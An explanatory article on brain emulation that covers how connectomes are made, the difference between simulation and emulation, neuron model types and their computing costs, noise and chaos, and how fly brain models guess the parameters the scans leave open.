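# Running brains in software: how much emulations must be altered, and what the alterations do to ideas of mind

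## What is a brain emulation, and in what ways can it differ from the brain it copies?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the workings of all or part of a particular brain, so that it behaves like the original through the same internal processes. A model of nearly the whole brain is a whole-brain emulation, and one that also carries over an individual's memories and character is an upload. Nobody has built an upload, or even a convincing emulation of a worm, but neuroscientists have run cruder models of worm, fly and rodent circuits for years. Most want to understand how circuits produce perception, memory and decisions. Some also hope to test treatments for brain disease on a model before trying them on patients.

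Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out much of the field's vocabulary in *Whole Brain Emulation*, following a workshop in Oxford. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field's progress and made several of the definitions more precise. Every model they reviewed differs from the brain it is based on, sometimes unavoidably and sometimes by design.

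### Neurons, synapses and the chemistry around them

A neuron is a cell that receives signals through branching fibres, combines them, and sends its own signal down a longer fibre, the axon. In most animals that signal is a spike, an all-or-nothing pulse of voltage lasting about a millisecond. Neurons in the human cortex often average between 0.5 and 4 spikes a second, but in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* most neurons probably vary their voltage smoothly instead of spiking.

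Neurons meet at synapses. Usually the sending cell releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the receiving cell more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely to fire (inhibition). Some neurons also connect through gap junctions, pores that let electric current pass directly between cells.

Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, can spread through brain tissue and change how whole groups of neurons respond, over seconds or hours. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 of them in 2008, and noted their effects on mood, learning, perception and consciousness. The brain also contains non-neuronal cells called glia, which nourish and insulate neurons and clear away used transmitter. Nobody yet knows how much glia add to the brain's computations.

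The connections between neurons change in lasting ways, which is called plasticity. Synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes to hours, new ones form, and old ones disappear. Most neuroscientists think memory depends on plasticity.

### How researchers make a connectome

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. To make one, researchers treat a dead brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, then slice it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope images every section in enough detail to show single synapses. Software aligns the images into a stack and traces each neuron from one section to the next. People then proofread the tracing, because the software sometimes splits one neuron into several or merges several into one.

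Proofreading takes more labour than anything else. A fly neuron needs 20 to 30 minutes of it, and a mouse neuron, which has many more branches, can need 40 hours or more, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) maps the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. The mapping took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement by MRC LMB, one of the laboratories involved.

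The first connectome, of *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986 after 15 years of work, much of it done with coloured pens on printed micrographs. It combined sections from five worms (three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male), so it did not match any single worm. Later teams have mapped individual worms.

Electron microscopy shows a cell's shape but very little of its chemistry. The images can show that two neurons share twelve synapses, for example, but not which receptors those synapses have or how strongly one neuron drives the other. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, may help. Researchers swell the tissue with a polymer until an ordinary light microscope can resolve a synapse, and mark particular proteins with coloured labels. Nobody has yet done this for a whole mammalian brain at the necessary resolution.

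### Simulation and emulation

In everyday speech the two words are close to synonyms. Sandberg and Bostrom separated them: a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal chain of causes that leads to those results. They also gave a strict version. Write the brain's state at time $t$ as $x(t)$ and its input as $I$. One rule, $f$, carries the state forward, and another, $g$, turns the state into output:

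$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A model has its own state $X$ and its own rules $F$ and $G$. It simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It is also an emulation if $F$ is the same rule as the brain's rule $f$ when each state of the model is paired with exactly one state of the brain. For example, a voltage in a cell can be represented by a number in memory, as long as the number changes as the voltage would have.

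Taken literally, this standard is probably out of reach, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Such a model has to do something the original might have done, but not necessarily what it would have done. That leaves some room for alteration, though less than it may seem, because random noise tends to average out and an error that always pushes the same way does not.

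Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and add that an emulation reproduces the causes "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". A claim to have emulated a brain therefore means little unless it states the level. For example, a model could emulate the spikes passing between a fly's neurons while only imitating what happens inside each neuron.

Their illustration is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely produce a plausible fabrication, whereas an emulation would recover the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its author's brain. By this definition the diary model is a simulation, although usage is still inconsistent. Schons writes in his essay that language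 models are not brain simulators, because their architecture is so unlike a brain's, yet he told the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, that "in a sense" they are.

The 2025 report sets minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation, covering such things as wiring, cell types and neuromodulation, and treats accuracy as a separate matter to be measured afterwards. It reserves the phrase "whole brain" for models that include at least 90% of the neurons in the brain they represent.

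That threshold depends only on the number of neurons. A fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 meets it, with about 127,400 of the brain's roughly 140,000 neurons, but most of them did not fire while the model ran. In the same year, a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the full human number, but extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells.

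### What it takes to build one

Zanichelli and colleagues name three capabilities: recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running the resulting model in a body.

Researchers have to record neural activity while the animal is alive. They either insert electrodes or engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell is active, then film the glow. Electrodes can detect individual spikes, but from a few thousand cells at most. Filming can cover about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but usually too slowly to tell one spike from the next. Modellers use some of the recordings to set the numbers in their equations and others to test the finished model.

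Mapping a brain destroys it, so any recordings of its activity must be made first. Very few projects have both a wiring map and activity recordings from the same animal. In one, researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and then scanned its brain. More often a model combines one animal's wiring with recordings from others, so Schons expects the first emulations to be generic members of their species. An upload would need much more, because all its data would have to come from one person.

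To run the model, a computer repeatedly calculates each neuron's next state from its inputs, using equations that range from very simple to very detailed. A simulated or robotic body supplies sensory input and turns the model's output into movement.

### Five kinds of alteration

The simplest way an emulation can differ from the brain it copies is by leaving out detail. A program that lets a laptop play old console games reproduces the console's processor and memory but not the currents in its chips, and the games still work. Brain modellers hope that they can likewise ignore detail below some level. Shiu's fly model has no gap junctions, and it treats neurons that release dopamine as if they simply excited their targets. Modellers have to leave some detail out because nobody can measure or simulate every molecule in a brain. They choose how much to include, but it is still unknown which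 details a faithful emulation can do without.

Other details belong in the model, but the modeller has to guess them until someone measures them. The fly connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not the strength of each one, so Shiu's team used a single strength for the entire brain. They adjusted it until 100 spikes a second in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons drove a feeding motor neuron at about 80% of its maximum rate. Guesses like this are harder to keep track of than omissions, because a modeller can list the parts left out but can't tell that a number is wrong just by looking at it.

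An emulation can also differ from the original in its body. Scanning kills the animal, so the emulated brain needs a substitute for its body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed simulating the body in one program and its surroundings in another, or using a robot instead. They thought a brain model might manage without much of a body for a short time but not for long, because people deprived of sensation or movement develop mental deficits within days. The builders therefore have to provide some replacement, and its quality depends on them. Worm, fish and fly models already run in simulated bodies of varying realism.

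Neuroscientists sometimes model only part of a brain and supply artificial input in place of signals from the rest. The Blue Brain Project, for example, modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex and fed in noise where signals from other regions should have arrived. Models of mouse and human brains have to be partial if they are based on real wiring, because only small pieces of those brains have been mapped in detail. The whole fly brain has now been mapped, so researchers who model only its visual system do so by choice.

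Edits to a running model are always deliberate. To test their model, Shiu's team switched off selected neurons in it and compared the result with real flies in which genetic tools had silenced the same cells. Sandberg and Bostrom also foresaw giving an emulated brain simulated drugs or feeding signals directly into it. Editing an upload in these ways could change somebody's mood or memories.

### The sizes of nervous systems, and the state of the field in late 2026

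The fly figure below covers the whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord, which performs some of the functions of a spinal cord. The recording figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped to the level of synapses | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete, for several animals | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain |
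| Fruit fly | About 166,700 | Complete | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, partly proofread | About 1 million |
| Human | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of cortex, almost none of it proofread | Small samples from patients |

Wiring maps have advanced fastest. The male fly map appeared in September 2026, three months after a team led from Harvard Medical School and Princeton University published a map of an adult fly's central nervous system, as reported in Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026). Mapping a whole mouse brain is a far bigger job. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that the proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks the complete map could be made in about five years for $100 million, mainly because software can take over most of the proofreading and newer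 methods make neurons easier to tell apart. He thinks a well-validated emulation of a brain with under a million neurons could follow within three to eight years. His optimistic date for a human brain emulation is the late 2040s, with an error margin of 20 to 50 years.

Recording neural activity lags well behind scanning preserved tissue. No team has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. The worm is hard to record despite its small size because it bends and thrashes too much for software to keep track of its cells. In mice, brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes cannot follow single cells much more than a millimetre down. Preserved tissue can be scanned over years, but activity has to be recorded while the tissue is alive. For mammals, modellers will therefore have to infer much of what neurons do from their wiring and chemistry, and nobody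 has yet shown that this works for any whole brain.

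## How much biological detail must be dropped to run a brain on a computer?

No model of a whole brain includes individual molecules, and the largest models keep little besides spikes and connections. Modelers leave out details partly because computing power is limited and partly because they are unsure which ones matter. Existing supercomputers can do arithmetic fast enough for a crude model of every neuron in the human brain, but moving the data around is harder.

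### From point neurons to molecules

The voltage inside a resting neuron is usually about 70 millivolts (mV) lower than the voltage outside. Inputs push it up or down, and if it rises far enough the neuron spikes. A point neuron reduces the whole cell to this one voltage. The most common version, which Shiu's fly model uses, is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

$$C\,\frac{dV}{dt} = -g_L\,(V - E_L) + I(t)$$

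Here $V$ is the voltage and $t$ is time. $C$ is the capacitance, which sets how much charge it takes to change the voltage. $g_L$ is the leak conductance, which sets how easily charge escapes through the membrane, and $E_L$ is the resting voltage that the leak pulls the cell back towards. $I(t)$ is the current coming in from synapses. The equation cannot produce a spike by itself, so modellers add a rule that when $V$ reaches a threshold, the program records a spike, resets the voltage and briefly holds it at the reset value.

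Take a neuron with a capacitance of 200 picofarads, a leak of 10 nanosiemens, a resting and reset voltage of −70 mV and a threshold of −50 mV. A steady current of 300 picoamps would eventually raise the voltage by $I/g_L = 30$ mV, to −40 mV, if no spike intervened. The ratio $C/g_L$, here 20 milliseconds (ms), sets the pace. Starting from rest,

$$V(t) = -40 - 30\,e^{-t/20}$$

with $t$ in milliseconds. The voltage reaches about −58 mV after 10 ms and −51 mV after 20 ms, and it crosses the threshold at $20 \ln 3$, or about 22 ms. If the program then holds the neuron at rest for 2 ms, it fires about 42 times a second. Half the current would raise the voltage only to −55 mV, and the neuron would never fire.

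Real input arrives in pulses. Suppose each incoming spike raises the voltage by 5 mV, and the effect then fades at the same 20 ms pace. Four spikes arriving together reach the threshold. Spikes arriving 10 ms apart never do, however long they continue, because their effects add up to less than 13 mV. So even a point neuron responds to the timing of its inputs, though it cannot respond to where on the cell they arrive.

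More realistic models require more computation. The figures below, from Zanichelli and colleagues, are arithmetic operations per neuron for each millisecond of brain time.

| Model | What it tracks | Operations per ms | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | One voltage | 4–40 | Cell shape, ion channels, bursts of spikes |
| Izhikevich | Voltage and a recovery variable | 10–40, or up to thousands for high accuracy | Cell shape, ion channels |
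| Hodgkin–Huxley | Voltage and the state of several ion channels | A few hundred to well over 1,000 | Cell shape, and any channel types not added |
| Compartment model | Voltage and channels in each segment of the cell | Grows with the number of segments | Most of the cell's chemistry |
| Molecular dynamics | The position of every atom | Impractical for a whole neuron | Very little |

Ion channels are pores that let charged atoms through the membrane. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, based on experiments on the squid's giant axon, has separate equations for sodium and potassium channels. These equations produce a spike with a realistic shape without an added rule. Neurons have many other types of channel, which modellers can add if they have the measurements.

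A compartment model also represents the cell's shape. Neurons receive most of their input on long branches called dendrites, and voltage can differ from branch to branch. Synapses close together on a branch can set off a local spike that they could not produce if they were far apart. A detailed model may have thousands of segments, though two to five may be enough in many situations.

Molecular dynamics simulates individual atoms, but typical simulations cover picoseconds or nanoseconds, and even the best hardware extends this to only a few microseconds. An ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect molecular simulations to supply numbers for coarser models rather than run brains directly.

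Most large models omit gap junctions, neuromodulators and glia, even when they describe each neuron in detail. These features do not belong to any one level. A modeller can add a gap junction to any of the voltage models, as a current proportional to the voltage difference between two cells. A neuromodulator would have to change the settings of many neurons at once, and glia would need their own equations.

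### Scale separation

A modeller who stops at one level of detail assumes that everything below it matters only through a few summary quantities. Sandberg and Bostrom use the term "scale separation" for the condition that makes this assumption safe. Computers have it, which is why a laptop can run old console games. So does a laser, whose light follows simple large-scale equations although it comes from vast numbers of atoms. Their counterexample is turbulent water, where small eddies keep changing the large ones, so no summary of the small scale is good enough.

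One can state the condition with the notation used earlier for a brain's state. Let $x$ be the full microscopic state, $f$ the rule that carries it forward (leaving inputs aside), and $s(x)$ the summary that the model keeps. Scale separation holds if some rule $F$ satisfies

$$s(f(x)) \approx F(s(x))$$

The summary of a brain's state must be enough on its own to predict the next summary. It fails if two brain states share a summary now but have different ones later.

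Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation might be able to leave out the chemistry of the synapse and use a simple rule for changes in signal strength. Alternatively, it might need to include the chemistry but could track concentrations instead of individual molecules. They listed eleven possible levels of emulation, and an informal poll at their workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons, level 5 adds ion channels and compartments, and level 6 adds the concentrations of transmitters and other chemicals. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that emulations might need to go down to protein complexes, at least at first. The poll is weak evidence. Zanichelli and colleagues want to settle the question in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can collect enough data to compare levels.

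A brain's sensitivity to small events is not enough to make scale separation fail. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's sensory decisions. That result counts against models that average over groups of neurons, but not against models that represent each neuron separately. Similarly, if the random opening of one ion channel sometimes makes a cell fire, a model can leave out the channel and add random noise of the right size instead.

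Hidden differences with consistent effects are more dangerous. Two synapses might have equal strength, but one might contain proteins that will make it strengthen after the next burst of activity. A model that stores only strength would treat them as identical and go wrong as soon as the animal learned something. The modeller could add a variable for the proteins, but if each fix revealed another missing variable, the model would keep growing until it left out little of the biology. Slow feedback could cause similar trouble, because activity changes which proteins a neuron makes, and those proteins change its later activity. A model without this loop might be accurate for seconds and wrong after a day. If no level of detail above atoms were sufficient, whole-brain emulation would be out of reach in practice, although models of particular circuits could still be useful.

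### What it costs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations per second of brain time and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The low end assumes point neurons with simple synapses, while the high end assumes neurons with five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments and synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with use.

| | Neurons | Operations per second | Memory |
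|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse brain | 70 million | 21–280 trillion | 1–2 terabytes |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 26–344 quadrillion | 1.3–2.6 petabytes |

The human row assumes that a human neuron needs as much computation as a mouse neuron, which is shaky because most of the computation is for synapses. An integrate-and-fire equation needs at most 40,000 operations a second, so even in the model that needs the least computation, most of the 300,000 must be for synapses. Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain also vary widely. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives a thousand trillion, while *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hundred trillion.

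An emulation could need more computation than either scenario. Both leave out neuromodulators, glia and long-term plasticity, so a brain running on either could not form new memories. Modeling each neuron with hundreds of compartments would also increase the computation proportionally. Sandberg and Bostrom's own estimates for a human brain ranged from $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$ operations per second, depending on the level of detail.

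### Why memory and communication run out first

One Blackwell Ultra, a recent graphics processor, can do the arithmetic for a mouse brain but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. Holding the model would take four to eight of them. For a human brain, the estimates above come to 1.5% to 20% of the peak arithmetic speed of El Capitan, a leading American supercomputer, but 24% to 48% of its fast memory.

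Even when a model fits on the computer, the processors spend much of their time waiting for data. When a neuron spikes, the program looks up each of its synapses, often thousands of them scattered through memory, and does a very small calculation for each. The target neurons may also be on other chips. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, each process sent messages to about 19,000 others on average, and the average message held 357 bytes. Network links work best with messages of several thousand bytes, so sending these one by one would use only about 4% of a link's capacity. The team therefore bundled them. Because a spike takes time to travel down an axon, the program could also send messages while it was still calculating the steps before the spike's arrival.

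Hardware trends have worsened the imbalance between arithmetic speed and bandwidth. Zanichelli and colleagues report that over the past two decades, peak arithmetic speed has grown 3-fold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for bandwidth between chips.

Lu and colleagues' Fudan University simulation, mentioned earlier, shows the effect. Their cluster of 14,012 graphics processors had a theoretical peak of 126 quadrillion operations per second, almost five times the low estimate for a human brain. Their model used point neurons averaging only about 560 synapses each. Even so, one second of brain time took 65 seconds to simulate when neurons averaged 7 spikes a second, and 119 seconds at 30 spikes a second. Lu and colleagues attribute the slowness to memory access and communication, not arithmetic.

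Programs can save work by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it, instead of every 0.1 ms. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this could cut the arithmetic by a few orders of magnitude. The savings are smaller in busy, densely connected networks, and also for Hodgkin–Huxley neurons because their voltages change constantly.

### What a human-scale run leaves out

In the still larger CerebroSim run of September 2026, Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They divided the brain into about 20,000 small blocks and used MRI scans to estimate how many neurons each block holds and how strongly the blocks connect. They then filled the blocks with integrate-and-fire neurons and used random spikes in place of background activity.

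The model has no dendrites and no map of individual connections. The program draws each synapse's strength and delay at random from a bell curve, and the synapses never change. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they thought there was too little evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain.

These omissions also made the run feasible by saving memory. Since the synapses are random and fixed, the program can regenerate the same ones from a short formula whenever a neuron fires, instead of storing them. In a test on a small part of the model, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the usual amount. The method would not work for a copy of a particular brain, whose synapses come from a scan and not from a formula. It also would not work for a brain that learns, because the program would have to store every change.

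The team simulated a normal and an epileptic brain, and in a sample of 5,638 neurons the epileptic version fired in more irregular clusters. They acknowledge that the output of such simulations does not match real functional MRI scans, which track blood oxygen. The run is good evidence that a computer can handle a network of human size, but it provides very little evidence about whether a network built this way works like a human brain.

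### Time steps, rounding and random numbers

Time passes continuously in a brain, but a digital computer usually has to divide it into steps. Lu and colleagues used steps of 1 ms and the simplest method, forward Euler, which calculates how fast the voltage is changing and holds that rate constant until the next step. For the example neuron above, each step closes 5% of the remaining gap to −40 mV. The first step adds 1.5 mV, the second about 1.4 mV, and the neuron fires on the 22nd, very close to the exact answer. With steps of 5 ms, it would fire after 20 ms, 2 ms too early. Even with 1 ms steps, two spikes half a millisecond apart can fall in the same step, and the program then treats them as simultaneous.

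Computers also round off numbers. Lu and colleagues checked their arithmetic by also running an isolated part of the network on ordinary processors. Over one simulated second, the spike times matched to the millisecond, and the relative mean square error in the voltages was below one in 10,000. This suggests that rounding does little harm over short periods, but the check would miss any error common to both versions, such as one caused by too long a time step.

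Over longer periods, small errors can grow. In *Interplay of synaptic noise and chaos determines limits of cortical reliability*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2018) started detailed simulations of cortex from identical conditions and then disturbed them slightly. Even disturbances too weak to trigger a spike made the voltages diverge chaotically. A rounding error is a disturbance of this kind, so two computers that add the same numbers in different orders could produce different spikes.

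The noise in a simulation is usually artificial too. A formula turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random but is determined by the seed. With the same seed and the same order of arithmetic, a simulated brain could repeat a second of activity spike for spike, which no real brain can do. Accuracy probably depends more on whether the noise has the right size and occurs in the right places than on whether it is truly random.

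### One extra spike

One objection to the whole project is that, with all these errors, the copy would very soon stop doing what the original would have done. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, recorded from neurons in the whisker area of the cortex in living rats and found that one extra spike in one neuron leads to about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. If each of those had the same effect, the third round would contain about 22,000 extra spikes. Inhibition and overlapping connections must limit the growth in practice, but a model that gets a single spike wrong will probably soon get the timing of a great many others wrong, and no realistic improvement in scanning or computing would prevent this.

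The original brain has the same problem. London and colleagues calculated that this amplification causes voltage fluctuations in the cortex of 2.2 to 4.5 mV that carry no information. In the example neuron, that is 11% to 22% of the distance from rest to threshold. A brain that works despite this noise can hardly depend on the exact time of every spike. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire. The alternative was that it uses large, sudden jumps in voltage, but they very rarely saw these.

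With this much noise in the brain, Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard, that errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, looks achievable for random errors. But some errors in timing would still matter. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* describes neurons in an input layer of the touch cortex that fire within milliseconds of a touch, with almost as little variation as is theoretically possible. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) used a detailed model of rat cortex and found that the random release of transmitter makes activity diverge quickly, but that weak sensory input can briefly override the chaos and produce reliable spikes. An emulation may therefore need to reproduce the brain's response to a touch accurately, even if its background activity differs. Consistent errors, such as a missing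 ion channel that makes every neuron slightly too excitable, also remain a problem.

### Replacing a neuron's insides

Modellers can also replace the details of a neuron instead of leaving them out. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, started from a compartment model of a large neuron in rat cortex, with 12 types of ion channel in each segment of its dendrites. They fed it random patterns of input and recorded its voltage and spikes. They then trained artificial neural networks, layered programs used in machine learning, to predict this output from the same input.

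A network with a single hidden unit was enough to imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron. The detailed neuron took seven layers of 128 channels each. The published version of the work, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. These numbers are upper limits, since training may have missed a smaller network that also works.

Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, which sit at excitatory synapses and pass much more current when the voltage nearby is already high, so the effect of one synapse depends on activity at its neighbours. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the model, a network with one hidden layer could match it. A point neuron's synapses have no positions, so it leaves out the interaction that made the detailed neuron hard to imitate.

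The seven-layer network explained about 95% of the variation in voltage and ran several orders of magnitude faster than the compartment model. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, it assigned a higher spike probability to the one with the spike about 99% of the time. But very few of the thousand milliseconds in a second contain a spike, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false spikes. In the test with the simple neuron, Beniaguev and colleagues accepted false alarms in 0.2% of the milliseconds without a spike. That comes to about two false spikes a second, for a neuron that fired only about twice a second, although many of them were probably near misses.

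Such errors matter more in a circuit, where every neuron's output becomes another's input. Oláh, Pedersen and colleagues (2022), in *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, trained several types of artificial network to reduce the computation needed for detailed circuit simulations. *Multitask learning of a biophysically-detailed neuron model* tests a more ambitious version, which predicts the voltage in every compartment. It ran 1,000 neurons about a hundred times faster than the original model but failed to predict spikes, which makes it a poor choice for circuits with feedback.

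A brain model built from such replacements would emulate the interactions between neurons but only simulate what happens inside each one. Each replacement is trained to match a compartment model rather than a living cell, so it also lacks whatever that model left out. And because it has no ion channels, a researcher testing a drug that blocks one would have to go back to the compartment model and train a new network.

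## What has to be guessed because the scan does not show it?

Even a point neuron needs a threshold, and a compartment model needs a density for every type of ion channel. Physiologists get these numbers by putting an electrode on a living cell. Few connectomes come with such recordings, so a modeller simulating one has to find the numbers elsewhere or guess them.

The simplest guess is that all cells are alike and all synapses are alike. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) made this guess in the fly model mentioned earlier, which they described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*.

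| What the images leave open | Why it matters | What Shiu and colleagues assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of each synapse | Sets how far a spike moves the next cell's voltage | All synapses equally strong |
| Delay | Decides which inputs arrive together | 1.8 ms everywhere |
| Receptor types | Decide whether a transmitter excites or inhibits, and for how long | One sign per neuron, with effects that fade over about 5 ms |
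| Electrical properties of each neuron | Set how much input it needs and how long the effect lasts | Rest at −52 mV, threshold at −45 mV and a 20 ms time constant for all |
| Background activity and neuromodulators | A hungry fly and a fed fly can respond differently with the same wiring | No firing without input, no neuromodulation |
| Learning rules | Decide how experience changes the synapses | Synapses never change |

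The images help with some of these guesses. Software can predict a neuron's transmitter from the images, and the number of synapses gives some indication of a connection's strength. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), an essay on a craze for hobby projects built on the male fly connectome, calls the wiring "a partial, but important set of constraints".

### One constant for a whole brain

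For each pair of connected neurons, Shiu and colleagues calculated a weight:

$$w_{ji} = s_j \times n_{ji} \times 0.275\ \text{mV}$$

Here $n_{ji}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, and $s_j$ is $+1$ if neuron $j$ excites its targets and $-1$ if it inhibits them. The team set the last number by hand, using the feeding response described earlier. The other numbers came from older recordings and models of flies.

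When neuron $j$ spikes, the program waits 1.8 ms and adds $w_{ji}$ to the drive on neuron $i$. The drive soon fades, and the voltage responds to it slowly. Solving the equations for a single synapse gives a peak voltage change of about 0.04 mV. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so one spike can fire a resting neuron only if it arrives through about 160 synapses. About 50 are enough if the sending neuron keeps firing 100 times a second.

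Whether a neuron excites or inhibits others has to be guessed from which transmitter it releases and what that transmitter does. Software predicts the transmitter at each synapse, and Shiu and colleagues counted a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its synapses seemed to release GABA or glutamate. But glutamate can either excite or inhibit in flies, and about a quarter of the neurons in the map seem to use it. When the team reran the model with glutamate as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the false-alarm rate in their largest test rose from 1% to 16%.

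That test concerned the proboscis, which a fly extends when it tastes sugar. The team activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, using optogenetics, in which light switches on neurons that carry an added light-sensitive protein. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and ten of them did. Of the 95 predicted to have no effect, four made it extend.

Other predictions were harder to get right by luck. Earlier work had suggested that Ir94e neurons, a little-known group of taste neurons, attract flies to salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was strong, and they did the same in real flies. In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly,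 though the counts alone might suggest that both would activate it. Imaging in live flies matched the prediction. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the cell, but nobody has yet checked this in a fly.

Altogether, 91% of 164 predictions held. This slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because most of the 106 types have no effect on the proboscis, and answering "no" every time would have scored 87% on that test. Without that test, the figure is 84%, which is still impressive for a model with one adjustable constant. The results depended on the wiring. After the team shuffled the connection weights, sugar activated the feeding motor neuron in only 1 of 100 runs, instead of all of them. The exact value of the constant mattered much less. With the sensory input adjusted to compensate, accuracy was 88% when the team raised the constant by 30% and 85% when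 they lowered it by 30%.

Shiu and colleagues could explain some of the failures. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it did nothing in the model. Phantom is inhibitory and probably works by quieting another inhibitory cell that holds back the feeding circuit. Neurons in the model don't fire without input, so that second cell had no activity for Phantom to suppress. Another cell type, Usnea, seems to signal with a neuropeptide, a small chain of amino acids that can act as a neuromodulator. When the team blocked neuropeptide processing in Usnea, it affected the flies' behavior in the same way as silencing the whole cell.

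### The same constants in a second fly

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran the same equations and constants on a map of 172,433 neurons from another fly. Before connecting the network to a virtual body, they tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, using pass marks written down in advance, and seven passed.

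Sugar was only barely among the seven. In the second fly, the input that Shiu's team had used to set the constant did not make the feeding motor neuron fire, and doubling that input produced only about two spikes a second. The two maps were made with different software for detecting synapses, and the software used for the second map found far fewer synapses on some cells. So a constant that suits one map may be wrong for another, even within a species.

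Several of the other failures come from missing biology. The giant fibre, a neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump, did not drive its motor neuron. In the animal, the two cells connect mainly through gap junctions, which the map does not show, and it records only 13 ordinary synapses between them. When Minnick and colleagues added a connection equivalent to 208 synapses on each side, the motor neuron fired once for every giant fibre spike. Some steering neurons turn a walking fly by reducing activity on one side of the body, but the simulated network starts out silent, so there is no activity to reduce.

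The worst mismatch was in the sense of smell. In a living fly, an odour activates 5% to 10% of the Kenyon cells, which take part in odour learning. In the model it activated 68%, and nearly as many kept firing after the odour had gone. The team had to cut the output of one class of neuron to 15% of its assumed strength to bring the figure into the fly's range. The wrong guess about that strength also spoiled learning. When Minnick and colleagues added a rule that weakens synapses after punishment, the uncorrected model learned to avoid an odour even if the punishment came without it, while the corrected model did so only when the two came together.

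They also found a rough guide to when anatomy is enough. Pathways onto a single identified neuron worked, at some level of input, if they supplied at least 2% of that neuron's synapses, but not if they supplied 0.03% or less. The cut-off depends on the model's constants, so it may not apply to real flies.

### Letting a task choose the numbers

A modeller can also let a computer search for the missing values. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) did this for the parts of the fly's brain that detect motion. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, arranged in 721 repeating columns that correspond to facets of the eye. Many of these neurons do not spike in real flies, so the model gives them smoothly varying voltages.

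Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties. In their model, all synapses from one type to another have the same strength, so ten are exactly twice as strong as five, but that strength can differ between pairs of types. That left 734 unknown numbers: a resting voltage and a time constant for each type, and about 600 synaptic strengths. Without the wiring map, there would have been more than a million unknowns.

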